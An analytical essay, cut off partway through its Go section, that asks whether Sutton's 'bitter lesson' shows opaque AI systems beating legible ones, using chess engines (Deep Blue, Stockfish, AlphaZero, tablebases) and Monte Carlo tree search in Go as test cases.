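# Hand-Coded Knowledge and Legibility in Readings of the Bitter Lesson

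## The bitter lesson and the claim that opaque beats legible

The bitter lesson is Rich Sutton's claim that, in artificial intelligence research, general methods that exploit growing computation beat methods with human knowledge built in, and that researchers keep having to relearn this. He made the claim in a two-page essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who pioneered reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

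Some readers also take the essay to show that opaque systems beat legible ones. A system is legible if people can understand how it reaches its outputs, and opaque otherwise. Many of the programs that lost in Sutton's history consisted of rules and features that people had written and could presumably read. Today's winners are neural networks with billions of learned numbers, which nobody can read in any useful sense. These readers conclude that developers under competitive pressure will sooner or later give up on legible designs.

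On its face, Sutton's distinction is between hand-coded knowledge, meaning facts, rules or features of a domain that people wrote into a system, and whatever the system discovered for itself. The claim that opaque beats legible relies on a different distinction, so it needs something to connect the two.

### Sutton's argument

Sutton's argument starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. He writes that most researchers work as if the computation available to them were constant. If it were, adding domain knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance, and over a typical project it does help. But over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it outperform those that rely on domain knowledge. The two he names are learning and search, which means generating and testing many candidates, such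 as chess moves, and keeping the best.

Sutton concedes that building in human knowledge and relying on computation need not conflict, but says that in practice they tend to. Two of his reasons concern how researchers work. Time spent on one approach is time taken from the other, and researchers become attached to the approach they have invested in. His third reason is technical. He thinks that built-in knowledge complicates a method in ways that make it worse at using computation.

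Sutton gives four examples. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture the special structure of the game. Search also succeeded in Go twenty years later, where programs learned to judge positions by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, programs with knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract competed in the 1970s against hidden Markov models, which treat speech statistically as a sequence of hidden states that produce the sounds. The statistical methods won that competition, which was sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, and deep learning later relied even less on human knowledge. In computer vision, researchers once looked for edges, for solid shapes called generalized cylinders, or for SIFT features, a hand-designed way of describing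 patches of an image. Sutton says modern networks have discarded all this and keep only convolution (the same small filter applied across the whole image) and certain invariances.

He draws two conclusions from these cases. The first is that general-purpose methods that keep improving as computation grows are very powerful. The second is that researchers should stop building the contents of minds into machines and build in only methods that let a machine find those contents itself.

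In every example, then, Sutton contrasts what people put in with what search or learning produces. He never mentions interpretability, transparency or explanation. When he speaks of human understanding in chess and Go, he means people's understanding of the game, not of the programs. He comes closest when he reports the losing chess researchers' complaint that brute-force search "was not how people played chess", but they were objecting that the search didn't resemble human play. A program can work quite unlike a person and still be easy to follow, as a pocket calculator is.

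In his notes on the essay, the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen remarks that Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program, also contained a great deal of expert chess knowledge. He objects that the word "ultimately" gives no guidance, since it could mean five years or a hundred. He guesses, while admitting he has no evidence, that the self-taught approach of the later program AlphaZero would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. He also notes that in factoring large integers, better algorithms based on human understanding have brought far more progress than cheaper computation has. These are fair points about the scope of the lesson, but even if Sutton is right about all his cases, what follows for legibility is a separate question.

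### The wider inference

One passage does favour the wider reading. In his second conclusion, Sutton writes that "the actual contents of minds are tremendously, irredeemably complex", and he tells researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, multiple agents or symmetries. If there is no simple way to think about these contents, presumably nobody will find one by examining the inside of a trained system.

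That is a reasonable reading of the passage, but it goes a step beyond what Sutton concludes. He locates the complexity in the outside world and concludes that such contents "are not what should be built in". Reading is a different task from writing, and many people can look things up in an encyclopedia they could not have written. The passage counts against legibility only if contents too complex to write down beforehand are also too complex to read once a machine has found them, and Sutton gives no argument that they are.

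Other writers come closer to claiming that opaque beats legible. In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Wyeth (2025) asks whether anyone could write a clean, well-commented program for general intelligence, and suspects that intelligent algorithms "tend to get really complicated" as they approach the best possible performance. His first reason is deep learning and "more generally the bitter lesson", followed by several mathematical reasons. He labels the essay intuitive speculation. He also notes that the procedures for training and running a transformer, the network design behind current language models, are not very complicated, but the trained network is.

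A commenter on Wyeth's essay framed the same point as a dilemma, using the example that tires are usually black. If programmers write this fact and countless others like it into the source code, the code becomes horrifically complicated. The alternative is to write an algorithm that learns about tires. That algorithm may well be simple and legible, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and GPT-3 itself was still not legible.

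Cannell (2021) makes the boldest version of this claim in *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor*. In his account of recent machine learning, simpler, more general models, "ala the bitter lesson", repeatedly replace human design effort with automated optimization. Learned features replaced hand-made ones in vision, and transformers then replaced more elaborate architectures in language. People still design the architecture and the learning algorithm, but Cannell expects machines to take over that work too. He therefore predicts that interpretability will fail and that the descendants of deep learning will be "more of a black box, not less".

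A commenter objected that self-optimizing systems might be easier to read, since their parts would specialize, as regions of the brain do, and would have to exchange results in a form the other parts could use. Cannell softened his position in reply, saying that he had been exploring something of a worst case and was not convinced that interpretability is doomed. He thought the outcome depended on how fast systems grow in complexity, how the cost of interpreting them grows with that complexity, and how much anyone is willing to spend.

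In online discussions of AI safety, people also use the lesson to argue against hand-made interpretable features. An expert can sometimes pick a few meaningful quantities that let a small, readable model solve a hard problem, such as detecting clouds in satellite images of the Arctic. But somebody has to repeat this work in each domain, and general methods tend to overtake the result. This is a good argument against building legible systems by hand, but it leaves open whether a machine could find the readable features itself.

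Some skeptics of interpretability research make a related argument. According to Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, they cite the bitter lesson to argue that insights from studying a model's insides will never improve models for long, because such insights lead to customized designs, which lose to scale. Potts replies that the insights don't have to lead to customized designs. He points out that researchers who studied how transformers keep track of word order found schemes that scale better than the original one and helped make today's very long inputs possible. Other skeptics told him that quality and interpretability inherently conflict, so the best models will be uninterpretable. This second view is the one that matters for legible designs, and it doesn't depend on Sutton's history.

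According to 1a3orn's *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), many people blame the opacity of current systems on the giant blocks of trained numbers inside them and conclude that developers should build AI from other components. If opaque systems win because they are opaque, or because of something that always brings opacity with it, a company that followed this advice would fall behind and leave its rivals to set the direction of the field, with nothing gained. If only hand-coding loses, the company could let its systems discover what they need and still insist on a readable result. That might put it at some disadvantage, but how much would be an empirical question.

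### What legible means

People who argue about legibility often mean different things by it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and he distinguished three senses of transparency.

Simulatability is the strictest sense of transparency. It requires that a person can contemplate the entire model at once and, given an input and the model's parameters, can work through every calculation in reasonable time. Lipton notes that the work needed for one prediction is not always proportional to the model's size. For example, a balanced decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no tests that branches at each answer) with 131,071 nodes reaches any single prediction after sixteen tests. A person could follow those sixteen tests but could not hold the whole tree in mind.

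A model is decomposable if each of its parts (every input, parameter and calculation) has an intuitive explanation. For example, one node of a decision tree might pick out all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Lipton warns against trusting such explanations too far, because the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

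Algorithmic transparency is a property of the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will converge to a unique solution, but they have no such guarantee for modern deep learning. This sense of transparency matters less here because someone worried about what a deployed system will do wants to understand the trained system. A linear model with a hundred thousand inputs is unreadable even if its training is guaranteed to converge.

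Legibility is easy to confuse with inspectability, a weaker property. A system is inspectable if a person can read any step of its computation, even when there are too many steps to read them all. Neural networks are inspectable because anyone with the file can read any weight, but being able to read a weight doesn't mean knowing what it does in the network. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) describes such networks as "fully transparent" as mathematics but still epistemically opaque, because no scientist can know everything that bears on whether to trust their results.

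A result is checkable if a person or program can verify it without understanding how it was produced. If a machine outputs the two prime factors of a large number, a user can check them with a single multiplication, without knowing how the machine found them. Checkability may be all a user needs for some tasks, but it should not count as legibility. Otherwise, almost any system would become legible whenever it worked on an easily checked problem.

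### Three bridges

The inference from Sutton's essay to the fate of legible designs can now be set out as an argument:

1. Lesson: in the long run, general methods that exploit growing computation beat methods with hand-coded knowledge.
2. Bridge: if hand-coded knowledge loses, legible designs lose too.
3. Competition: developers under competitive pressure adopt the methods that win.
4. Therefore, developers under competitive pressure will give up legible designs.

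The lesson comes from Sutton, and the competition premise is plausible enough as a tendency. The inference depends mainly on the bridging premise, which those who draw the inference seldom state. That premise could be supported in at least three ways.

If being hand-coded and being legible are the same attribute, the bridge is trivially true and the conclusion follows. But this requires every hand-coded system to be legible and every discovered one to be opaque, and both claims look doubtful. Lipton denies that linear models, rule-based systems or decision trees are intrinsically interpretable, since an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, Wentworth (2022) extends the doubt to a simple textbook causal diagram, in which the season affects both rain and a lawn sprinkler,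 and these in turn wet the sidewalk. The diagram looks clear, but the mathematics doesn't use the words, and when he replaces "rain" and "sprinkler" with random strings, the same model looks a lot less interpretable. The labels record what the programmer hoped each part would stand for, but establishing that it does is as hard as it would be for a neuron in a network.

One commenter thought Wentworth's title was too strong, and the objection seems right. A hand-built model that solves a problem with five unlabeled parameters is easier to understand than a network that needs five thousand. But that is because the model is smaller, not because a person built it by hand.

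A weaker linking premise is only that hand-coding and legibility have gone together so far. In past contests the hand-coded system was usually the legible one, and it lost. This could be true of the past without supporting any forecast. Suppose a farmer tries a new seed only on irrigated fields and the old seed only on dry ones. The new seed wins every year, but the farmer still doesn't know how it would do without irrigation. Similarly, legible designs may have lost because they were legible, or because people had to write them by hand. These explanations lead to different predictions about a legible design discovered by a machine, which is the kind of design a cautious developer would want to build.

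*Constraint.* The last bridge does not depend on authorship. A legibility constraint requires a system to stay within forms people can read, such as small trees or networks with few connections. Any such constraint may make it harder for a system to use more computation. There is a simple mathematical reason to expect some loss of accuracy. Let F be all the systems that a given budget could produce, and L the legible ones among them. Since L is part of F, the lowest error in L can never be smaller than the lowest error in F.

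The inequality doesn't give the size of the gap, which could be zero. It also compares the best systems that exist in each set, but training may not find them, and a well-chosen restriction can make good systems easier to find. Convolution restricts a network, and by Sutton's account the winning vision systems kept it. A legibility constraint may therefore reduce performance a lot or hardly at all, and someone has to measure the effect. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) is one attempt, comparing how ordinary language models and their interpretable counterparts improve with computation.

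The constraint bridge is the most serious of the three. If it holds, legible designs lose to opaque ones whether or not the bitter lesson is true, so Sutton's history of chess and speech recognition adds little. Someone who relies on this bridge should argue for it directly and leave his essay out.

### Contests that separate the two

Crossing the two distinctions gives four kinds of system.

| | Legible | Opaque |
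|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | A dozen diagnostic rules that a doctor wrote and can recite | Thousands of interacting rules whose combined effect none of their authors can foresee |
| Discovered | A small decision tree that a program learned from patient records | A large neural network |

The inference that opaque beats legible rests on comparisons in which a legible system with hand-coded knowledge loses to an opaque system with discovered knowledge. The two systems differ in both legibility and the source of their knowledge, so the result cannot show which difference mattered. Adding more comparisons of this kind doesn't help, because each one changes both attributes at once.

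It would help to have contests in which the rivals differ in only one respect, either how much of their knowledge is hand-coded or how legible they are. If two opaque systems compete and the one with less hand-coded knowledge wins, the result supports Sutton but is not evidence against legibility. If two discovered systems compete and only one has to stay readable, the result bears on legibility alone. If a discovered system that people can follow beats a hand-coded system that nobody can, that is evidence against the claim that opacity wins contests, even though the rivals differ in both respects.

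There are few clean cases. *The Illusion of Replacement*, a 2026 review of whether general models make specialized ones obsolete, finds that the debate over built-in structure has relied mostly on assertion and isolated demonstrations, and it classes Sutton's argument as historical. It does report one relevant measurement, by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh, who trained neural networks to predict the forces between atoms, some with a physical symmetry built into the architecture and some without. How quickly the networks improved with scale depended on the architecture, and those with the symmetry kept their advantage as they grew.

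Both systems in that experiment are neural networks and presumably about equally hard to read, so the experiment comes close to isolating the effect of hand-coded knowledge and provides no evidence about the effect of legibility. The system with more hand-coded knowledge won. This fits a remark by Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, quoted by Nielsen, that the bitter lesson applies more where domain knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically.

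### Knowledge that enters through the data

Large language models discover their knowledge by learning to predict text, instead of having it written in as rules, and the result is opaque. They therefore belong in the bottom right-hand cell of the table, but they fit there imperfectly because people wrote the text. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, argues that Sutton's wording covers only the knowledge that researchers build into a system and leaves "a giant loophole" for the handmade material that the system trains on. A program can generate as much experience of chess or Go as it needs by playing, but a language model needs text that somebody has already written. On her account, scaling has made language models more dependent on handcrafted knowledge, while giving researchers less control over what goes into them.

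Developers commission some of this knowledge. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge on the billions of dollars they spend on doctors, PhDs and other experts who write questions and model answers for training. Millidge likens this to "a large-scale reprise of the expert systems era", when companies paid specialists to turn their thinking into rules. But specialists now help to produce a network that no specialist can read. Putting human knowledge into a system evidently does not make the system legible, which is another problem for anyone who equates human knowledge with legibility.

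In *Richard Sutton* (September 2025), Patel told Sutton that people cite the essay to justify scaling up language models. Sutton called it an interesting question whether these models are a case of the bitter lesson. He said they clearly use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of a losing approach that relied on human knowledge.

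In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton counts language models as both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. He says they made it possible to scale computation enormously, but will run short because the internet is finite and the world is much bigger. He also insists that there is "nothing wrong with prior knowledge", which in principle should help learning but in practice has hindered it. Asked for the essence of the lesson, he says that researchers should not let human knowledge distract them and should look for algorithms, fancy if necessary, that scale with computation rather than with human input.

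Like the essay, that restatement is about where knowledge comes from. If Sutton's forecast comes true, agents that learn from experience will displace language models, which are as opaque as any system ever built. Unless the new agents happen to be easier to read, this will be a separating case, and legibility will have played no part in the result.

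## Chess: Deep Blue, Stockfish and AlphaZero

Sutton's first example is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997. The wider reading of his essay implies that Deep Blue was harder to understand than the programs it displaced. Whether it was depends on how much people can understand by reading a chess program's search.

### Alpha-beta search

In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999), who designed the chips, traces the standard design for chess programs to Claude Shannon, who outlined it in 1949. Such a program generates its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those replies, and so on up to some limit. There it applies an evaluation function, which scores each position, usually in units of pawns, without looking further ahead. The program then works backwards using a rule called minimax. It takes the highest score among the continuations on its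 own turn and the lowest on the opponent's, on the assumption that the opponent will choose the most damaging reply.

Suppose the program has two moves, A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The replies to A lead to positions that score +3 and +5. The opponent would choose the first, so A is worth 3. The program then turns to B, and the first reply it tries leads to +1. B is worth 1 at most, because the opponent could choose this reply. Since A is already worth 3, the program drops B without scoring the last position. Alpha-beta search is minimax with cut-offs like this one, and it always arrives at the same value as full minimax.

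Let b be the number of legal moves in each position and d the depth of the search in plies, where a ply is one move by one side. Full minimax scores b^d final positions. If the program always tries the best move first, alpha-beta needs only b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1. In the example b and d are both 2, which gives three positions instead of four. The saving is much larger in a deep search. With good move ordering a program can look about twice as far ahead, according to Hsu, but with the worst ordering alpha-beta saves nothing. Klein (2022) demonstrates the saving in *Neural Networks for Chess* with a simple program that looks for a checkmate at a depth of three plies. Plain minimax visited 46,828 positions and alpha-beta visited 9,050.

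When the search ends, the program can print the line of best play, which runs from the chosen move through the expected replies to a final position and its score. In the example, this is A, then the reply that leads to +3. A person can play through the line on a board and judge whether the final position deserves its score. The line doesn't show what was wrong with B, but the program can also print the reply to B that leads to +1.

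### What Deep Blue contained

Deep Blue ran this kind of search on 480 custom chips. Its developers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, report in *Deep Blue* (2001) that it typically examined close to 200 million positions a second in quiet positions. In three minutes it covered every line to a depth of about twelve plies and followed some forcing lines to about forty.

Deep Blue's evaluation function added up values for about 8,000 chess patterns. The simplest were single pieces on single squares. A more elaborate table scored rooks on each file (a column of the board) by whether pawns blocked the file, how well the enemy guarded its far end and how close it was to the centre. Another rule gave a rook about half the value of an open file if the pawn in its way could capture an enemy pawn and so might soon leave the file. Campbell and colleagues say this rule was critically important in the second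 game against Kasparov.

The developers created and tuned most of these features by hand. After losing to Kasparov in 1996, they decided that the search was acceptable and spent the "vast majority" of their time before the rematch on the evaluation function. They left the code for parallel search largely untouched. Hsu adds that more software work could have made the machine two to four times faster, but the team worked on chess knowledge instead. One reason was that Cray Blitz, a program on a Cray supercomputer, had lost 4–0 in 1984 to a human master of comparable strength who knew how to exploit its weaknesses.

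Nielsen's point that Deep Blue held a lot of expert knowledge is, if anything, an understatement. Hsu thought its evaluation function was probably more complicated than any described in the computer chess literature. Deep Blue, the winner in Sutton's first example, may well have contained more hand-coded chess knowledge than the programs that lost.

Some evidence also suggests that the knowledge helped. In early 1997 a hardware bug slowed a single Deep Blue chip to roughly the search speed of the fastest commercial program on a personal computer. The team played the slowed chip against two leading commercial programs, and it won all ten games. Hsu reports that the chip repeatedly exploited serious positional weaknesses in its opponents. Ten games is a small sample, and the programs' search methods differed too, but raw speed can't explain the result. Klein, however, points to Fruit, a later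 program whose rather simple evaluation function let it search deeper and beat many competitors. More knowledge helps only if the program has time to use it, and Deep Blue's chips could apply their knowledge unusually quickly.

Hsu says that early chess programs emphasized "the emulation of the human chess thought process", until Chess 4.5 showed in the late 1970s that speed might be more fruitful. A program that really imitated a strong player would consider a few promising moves, each for a reason that a player could recognize. Schaeffer (2001) says in *A Gamut of Games* that Kasparov examined two positions a second, which makes 360 in three minutes, and a patient reader could get through a record of that length in an evening.

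In that sense the losing approach was more legible, since a person could follow the whole deliberation. But its difference from Deep Blue was mostly quantitative. Deep Blue's evaluation function also used concepts chess players talk about, such as king safety, passed pawns and trapped pieces, and its search followed a rule that can be explained in a paragraph. It had nothing resembling a large neural network. So the contest that opens Sutton's history gives little support to the claim that opaque systems beat legible ones, because the winner was an inspectable machine full of hand-coded knowledge.

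### Reading three minutes of search

Deep Blue was inspectable but still far from legible. In the actual match it averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches, so three minutes of search covered about 23 billion positions, compared with 36 billion at 200 million a second. At Kasparov's two positions a second, a person would need about 360 years without sleep to look at all 23 billion.

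Perhaps nobody needs to look at them all. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021) describes the result of alpha-beta search as a small certificate, which a program can verify in time proportional to its length. The certificate is small only compared with the full game. Klein cites an estimate of 35 legal moves in an average chess position. With b = 35 and d = 12, the formula above gives about 3.7 billion final positions, even with perfect move ordering. No person could read a certificate that long, though a computer could check it. It would also establish only that the move is best according to the evaluation function twelve plies ahead.

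The better argument for reading a search is that people can use it to answer specific questions. Someone who asks why the program didn't capture a pawn can look at the refutation, then ask about any move in it that they doubt. Each answer is a line of perhaps a dozen plies. Chess players regularly study with engines this way. They can get an account of any branch they ask about, but not an overall reason for the choice.

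Even this kind of inspection was imperfect in the 1997 machine. Campbell and colleagues report that the parallel search was non-deterministic because small timing differences affected which processor did which job, and that this made debugging much harder. They also could not directly measure how deep the chips had searched, so they estimated it from simulations.

People without access to the machine could judge it only by its moves, and they sometimes read too much into them. According to Klein, Kasparov's team studied a puzzling rook move from the first game and concluded that Deep Blue must have foreseen a checkmate twenty or more moves away. Hsu attributed the move to a bug. After the second game, Kasparov suspected that a human had chosen the bishop move 37.Be4, because he didn't believe a computer would pass up a pawn for a better position. Klein later analyzed the position for a few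 hours on a modern computer with Rebel 8.0, a commercial program from 1996, and it eventually chose the same move. Kasparov has since withdrawn the accusation. Although he was one of the best chess players in history, he could not tell from the moves what sort of process had produced them, even though that process was fairly simple.

### Stockfish replaces its evaluation function

Top engines kept using hand-written evaluation for more than two decades after Deep Blue. The clearest record of how this ended comes from Stockfish, a free engine that volunteers develop in public. Until 2020 Stockfish combined alpha-beta search with an evaluation function that experts had written using chess concepts and tuned through huge numbers of test games. On 6 August 2020 the developers added a small neural network as an alternative. Its type is called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". A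 chess move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can update part of the calculation rather than redo it all. The idea came from shogi, or Japanese chess.

Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports two tests of the network against the hand-written evaluation. The network gained about 93 points on the Elo scale, the standard measure of chess strength, over 60,000 fast games and about 89 over 40,000 slower ones. The gain in the first test corresponds to scoring 63% of the available points. Both versions used alpha-beta search, so the tests nearly isolate the effect of the evaluation function.

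Stockfish 12, in September 2020, was the first release to use the network by default. The developers kept the old evaluation as an option for three more years. A forum post on Lichess, an online chess site, quotes the project's documentation, which says that they deleted it from the code in August 2023, when it was about 250 points weaker. The first release without it was Stockfish 16.1, in February 2024. The Computer Chess Index (2026) lists these ratings for games at three speeds:

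| Version | Date | Evaluation | Short games | Long games | Very long games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 11 | January 2020 | Hand-written | 3158 | 3383 | 3440 |
| Stockfish 12 | September 2020 | Network by default | 3326 | 3488 | 3530 |
| Stockfish 16.1 | February 2024 | Network only | 3513 | 3614 | 3630 |
| Stockfish 18 | January 2026 | Network only | 3553 | 3627 | 3665 |

The step from version 11 to version 12 is worth 168 points in short games and 90 in very long ones. (The developers retuned the rest of the engine at the same time, so not all of it need come from the network.)

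The new evaluation was both learned and unreadable, so we can't tell from the rating gain which difference mattered, even though the gain looks like good support for the view that opaque beats legible. Users of the old engine could break a score down into terms such as king safety and pawn structure. Users of the new one still get the line of best play and the score at its end, but no such breakdown.

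To separate the effect of hand-coding from that of legibility, someone would have to keep the readable form and let a machine set the numbers. Deep Blue's developers did this once on a small scale. They had set the weights for pawn shelter, the wall of pawns in front of a king, by hand. They then used a training program to compare the machine's move preferences with expert moves, and found that these weights were systematically too low. The team raised them before the 1997 match, and Campbell and colleagues cite some evidence that play improved. Learning beat hand-tuning here, and the table of pawn-shelter values stayed as readable as before.

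*Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (Igami, 2017) compares Deep Blue with Bonanza, a program that won the computer shogi world championship in 2006. Bonanza's evaluation function was also a weighted sum of features, but its developer, the chemist Kunihito Hoki, fitted the weights to 50,000 professional games instead of choosing them himself. Most later shogi programs copied the method, so learned weights won in shogi before neural networks arrived. The example doesn't quite separate hand-coding from legibility, because Bonanza had 50 million weights, too many for anyone to take in. Each term is still easy to interpret, since it concerns something like the positions of three particular pieces.

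Chess suggests one link between hand-coding and legibility, which is that somebody has to be able to state a piece of knowledge to write it into a program. Klein recounts that Stefan Meyer-Kahlen, who wrote the program Shredder, asked a strong player what was wrong with one of its moves so that he could correct it, and was told, "Nah, you just don't play like that". Unlike a hand-written evaluation, a learned one can capture judgments of this sort, so some of what the network gained may be knowledge that was never legible in people either. That explains why the learned evaluation would be harder to read in places, but it doesn't show that all of it has to be.

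Stockfish also retained some hand-coded knowledge. Its first networks learned from the old engine's scores. *Chess AI* (Maharaj, Polson and Turk, 2021) explains that the network predicts what the classic evaluation would report after a moderately deep search, so it works as a multiplier of search depth. The network is about half as fast as the old function, but the quality of its evaluations makes up for this. More recently, the developers have added inputs of their own design. Stockfish 18 added inputs for which pieces are under threat, and its successor removed some of these as redundant and added others for pairs of pawns. People still choose some of the network's inputs, though they no longer decide how much each one counts.

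### AlphaZero searches less

Three years before Stockfish adopted its network, DeepMind had built a chess program with no hand-written evaluation at all. AlphaZero learned from millions of games against itself. Its neural network takes in a position and produces two outputs, an estimate of the result and a probability for each legal move. The search then concentrates on moves that look promising. At each step it follows the move a with the highest value of

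Q(a) + C · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)),

where Q(a) is the average result so far after that move, P(a) is the network's probability for it, n(a) is how often the search has tried it, N is the total for all moves in the position, and C controls how much the program explores. A move with a high probability gets early attention. As the visits accumulate, the bonus shrinks and the results matter more.

AlphaZero beat the Stockfish of its day while examining far fewer positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, almost 900 times as many.

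AlphaZero complicates the idea that legibility simply declined, though it doesn't separate legibility from hand-coded knowledge either. It searches about 14 million positions in three minutes. At two positions a second, a person could look at all of them in twelve weeks, while Deep Blue's three-minute search would take centuries. There are far fewer steps to read, but each includes a judgment by a large network that nobody can break down into reasons.

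Maharaj and colleagues illustrate how far one can get with such a record. They gave a famous chess problem, Plaskett's puzzle, to Stockfish 14 and Leela Chess Zero, an open project that set out to reproduce AlphaZero. In a corrected version of the puzzle, White can force checkmate in fifteen moves, starting with a knight check. Stockfish found it after 24 minutes on an ordinary processor. Leela examined 60 million positions without finding it.

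The search record shows that Leela went wrong by spending 92.5% of its effort on a capture and only 7.4% on the winning check. The network had given the capture a probability of 15.8% and the check 7.4%, so the search favored the capture from the start, and the benefit of the check doesn't appear until the search reaches the full checkmate. The researchers could also explain why Stockfish was slow. It searches moves that look unpromising to a lower depth, and the solution includes a sacrifice that looks terrible. The explanation for Stockfish ends in a rule that a programmer wrote, whereas the one for Leela ends in the 7.4% probability the network gave the check, and the search record doesn't show why the network produced that figure.

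### Chess without search, and the engines of 2026

A program can also play without searching. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes networks of up to 270 million parameters that score every legal move directly. The largest reached a blitz rating of 2895 against human players on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. A user sees only the score for each move, with no line of best play or refutation to examine.

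The network still depended on search for its training data, which consisted of 15 billion move values that Stockfish 16 had computed using about 24 years of processor time. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), which presents a rival network, describes this approach as distilling a search-based algorithm into a network. The calculation took place in advance, and the network retained its results in a form that nobody can read directly. Other researchers have looked for signs of look-ahead inside chess networks. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines BT4, a fifteen-layer Leela network that also plays at grandmaster level without search. If such a network does consider future moves, people have to reconstruct them from its internal activity, whereas a search program can list them.

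This design plays at grandmaster level, well short of the best engines, which suggests that opacity itself doesn't win chess games. Stockfish beats any human even on old hardware. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, gained up to 46 Elo points over its predecessor and can search over 500 million positions a second on the best machines. Stockfish 19 followed later that year with a further gain of up to 44 points. According to the project, Stockfish consistently takes first place in engine championships.

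Stockfish, the leading engine of 2026, is a hybrid. It combines alpha-beta search, which programmers wrote and anyone can inspect, with a learned evaluation that nobody can read. Its developers train the evaluation network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong Leela network. Competition led developers to abandon the readable evaluation function but not the inspectable search, and the engines that rely most on their networks have not become the strongest.

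### Endgame tablebases

Endgame tablebases are a good test of whether a modern engine would be legible if it had only search and no network, because they contain neither a network nor an evaluation function. A tablebase lists every position with a small number of pieces and gives the result of perfect play for each.

To build an endgame tablebase, a program first marks every position in which the side to move is checkmated as lost. It then marks a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. It repeats these two steps until nothing changes, and the remaining positions are draws. The only chess knowledge the programmers supply is the rules. Deep Blue had tablebases for all positions with up to five pieces, counting kings and pawns, and for some with six. Igami puts a complete five-piece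 set at about 7 gigabytes and a six-piece set at 1.2 terabytes.

By most standards this is as transparent as a program can be. Anyone can understand the procedure in a few minutes, look up any entry, and see which later entries it rests on. If the table also records the number of moves to checkmate, a second program can check every entry against its neighbours. But strong players who follow the longest wins often can't say what a particular move is for. Dozens of moves pass with no visible progress, and then the position is suddenly won. The table fully justifies each move by showing that every alternative is slower or fails, but it offers no plan or principle that a player could apply to another position.

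Tablebases are therefore discovered knowledge that can be inspected and checked but is still largely opaque. They are opaque because they cover so many cases and have no known shorter account, not because they contain learned weights. Some endgames do have a shorter account. Deep Blue's chips stored compact patterns for common endings, such as the drawn positions with a rook and pawn against a rook, and the designers used the tablebases to verify these patterns. Only one game of the 1997 match came near an ending that would have required the full tables, and Campbell and colleagues report that the patterns on the chips were enough in that game.

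## Go: random playouts and neural networks

A chess program searches until it reaches positions that its evaluation function can score. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 board, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. For decades, nobody could write a good evaluation function for the game. *Monte-Carlo tree search and rapid action value estimation in computer Go* (Gelly and Silver, 2011) puts the number of positions at more than 10^170, with up to 361 legal moves in each. The effect of a move may become clear only 50 or 100 moves later. Counting material gives a reasonable first estimate in chess but is almost useless in Go.

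Go programmers therefore relied on expert knowledge. Their programs took plausible moves from databases of many thousands of hand-entered patterns covering openings, corner sequences and local tactics. Some databases took strong players many person-years to build. According to Gelly and Silver, thirty years of such efforts gave programs the positional understanding of a weak amateur at best.

### Monte Carlo tree search

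The method that displaced these programs scores a position with playouts. In a playout, the program plays random moves for both sides until the game ends and records who won. A single random game is almost no evidence of who is ahead, but the share of wins over thousands of games gives a rough estimate. According to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), the physicist Brügmann wrote such a program for a small 9-by-9 board in 1993. It played better than random but worse than the hand-coded programs, and most researchers considered it a curiosity.

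In 2006 Rémi Coulom combined playouts with a tree of positions that grows during the search. This is Monte Carlo tree search, and it repeats four steps until time runs out:

1. *Select.* Starting from the current position, follow the most promising moves through the tree until you reach a position with a move that the search has not yet tried.
2. *Expand.* Add the position after that move to the tree.
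3. *Play out.* Play random moves from there to the end of the game.
4. *Update.* Go back along the path, adding one to the visit count of every move on it and one to the win count of each move made by the winner.

The usual rule for the first step, called UCT, picks the move with the highest value of

w/n + C · √(ln N / n),

where n is how many playouts have gone through the move, w is how many of those its player won, N is the number of playouts through the position as a whole, and C sets how much the program explores. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves that the program has seldom tried.

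Suppose C is 1 and the program has run ten playouts, winning five of seven through move A and one of three through move B. A scores 5/7 + √(ln 10 / 7), or about 1.29, and B scores 1/3 + √(ln 10 / 3), or about 1.21, so the next playout goes through A. If the program loses that playout, A's score falls to 1.17 and B's rises to 1.23. The program then tries B, even though B has won a smaller share of its playouts. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most playouts.

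The rules are the only part of these steps that is specific to Go. With unlimited playouts, the values converge to those of a full minimax search.

### How the pattern databases lost

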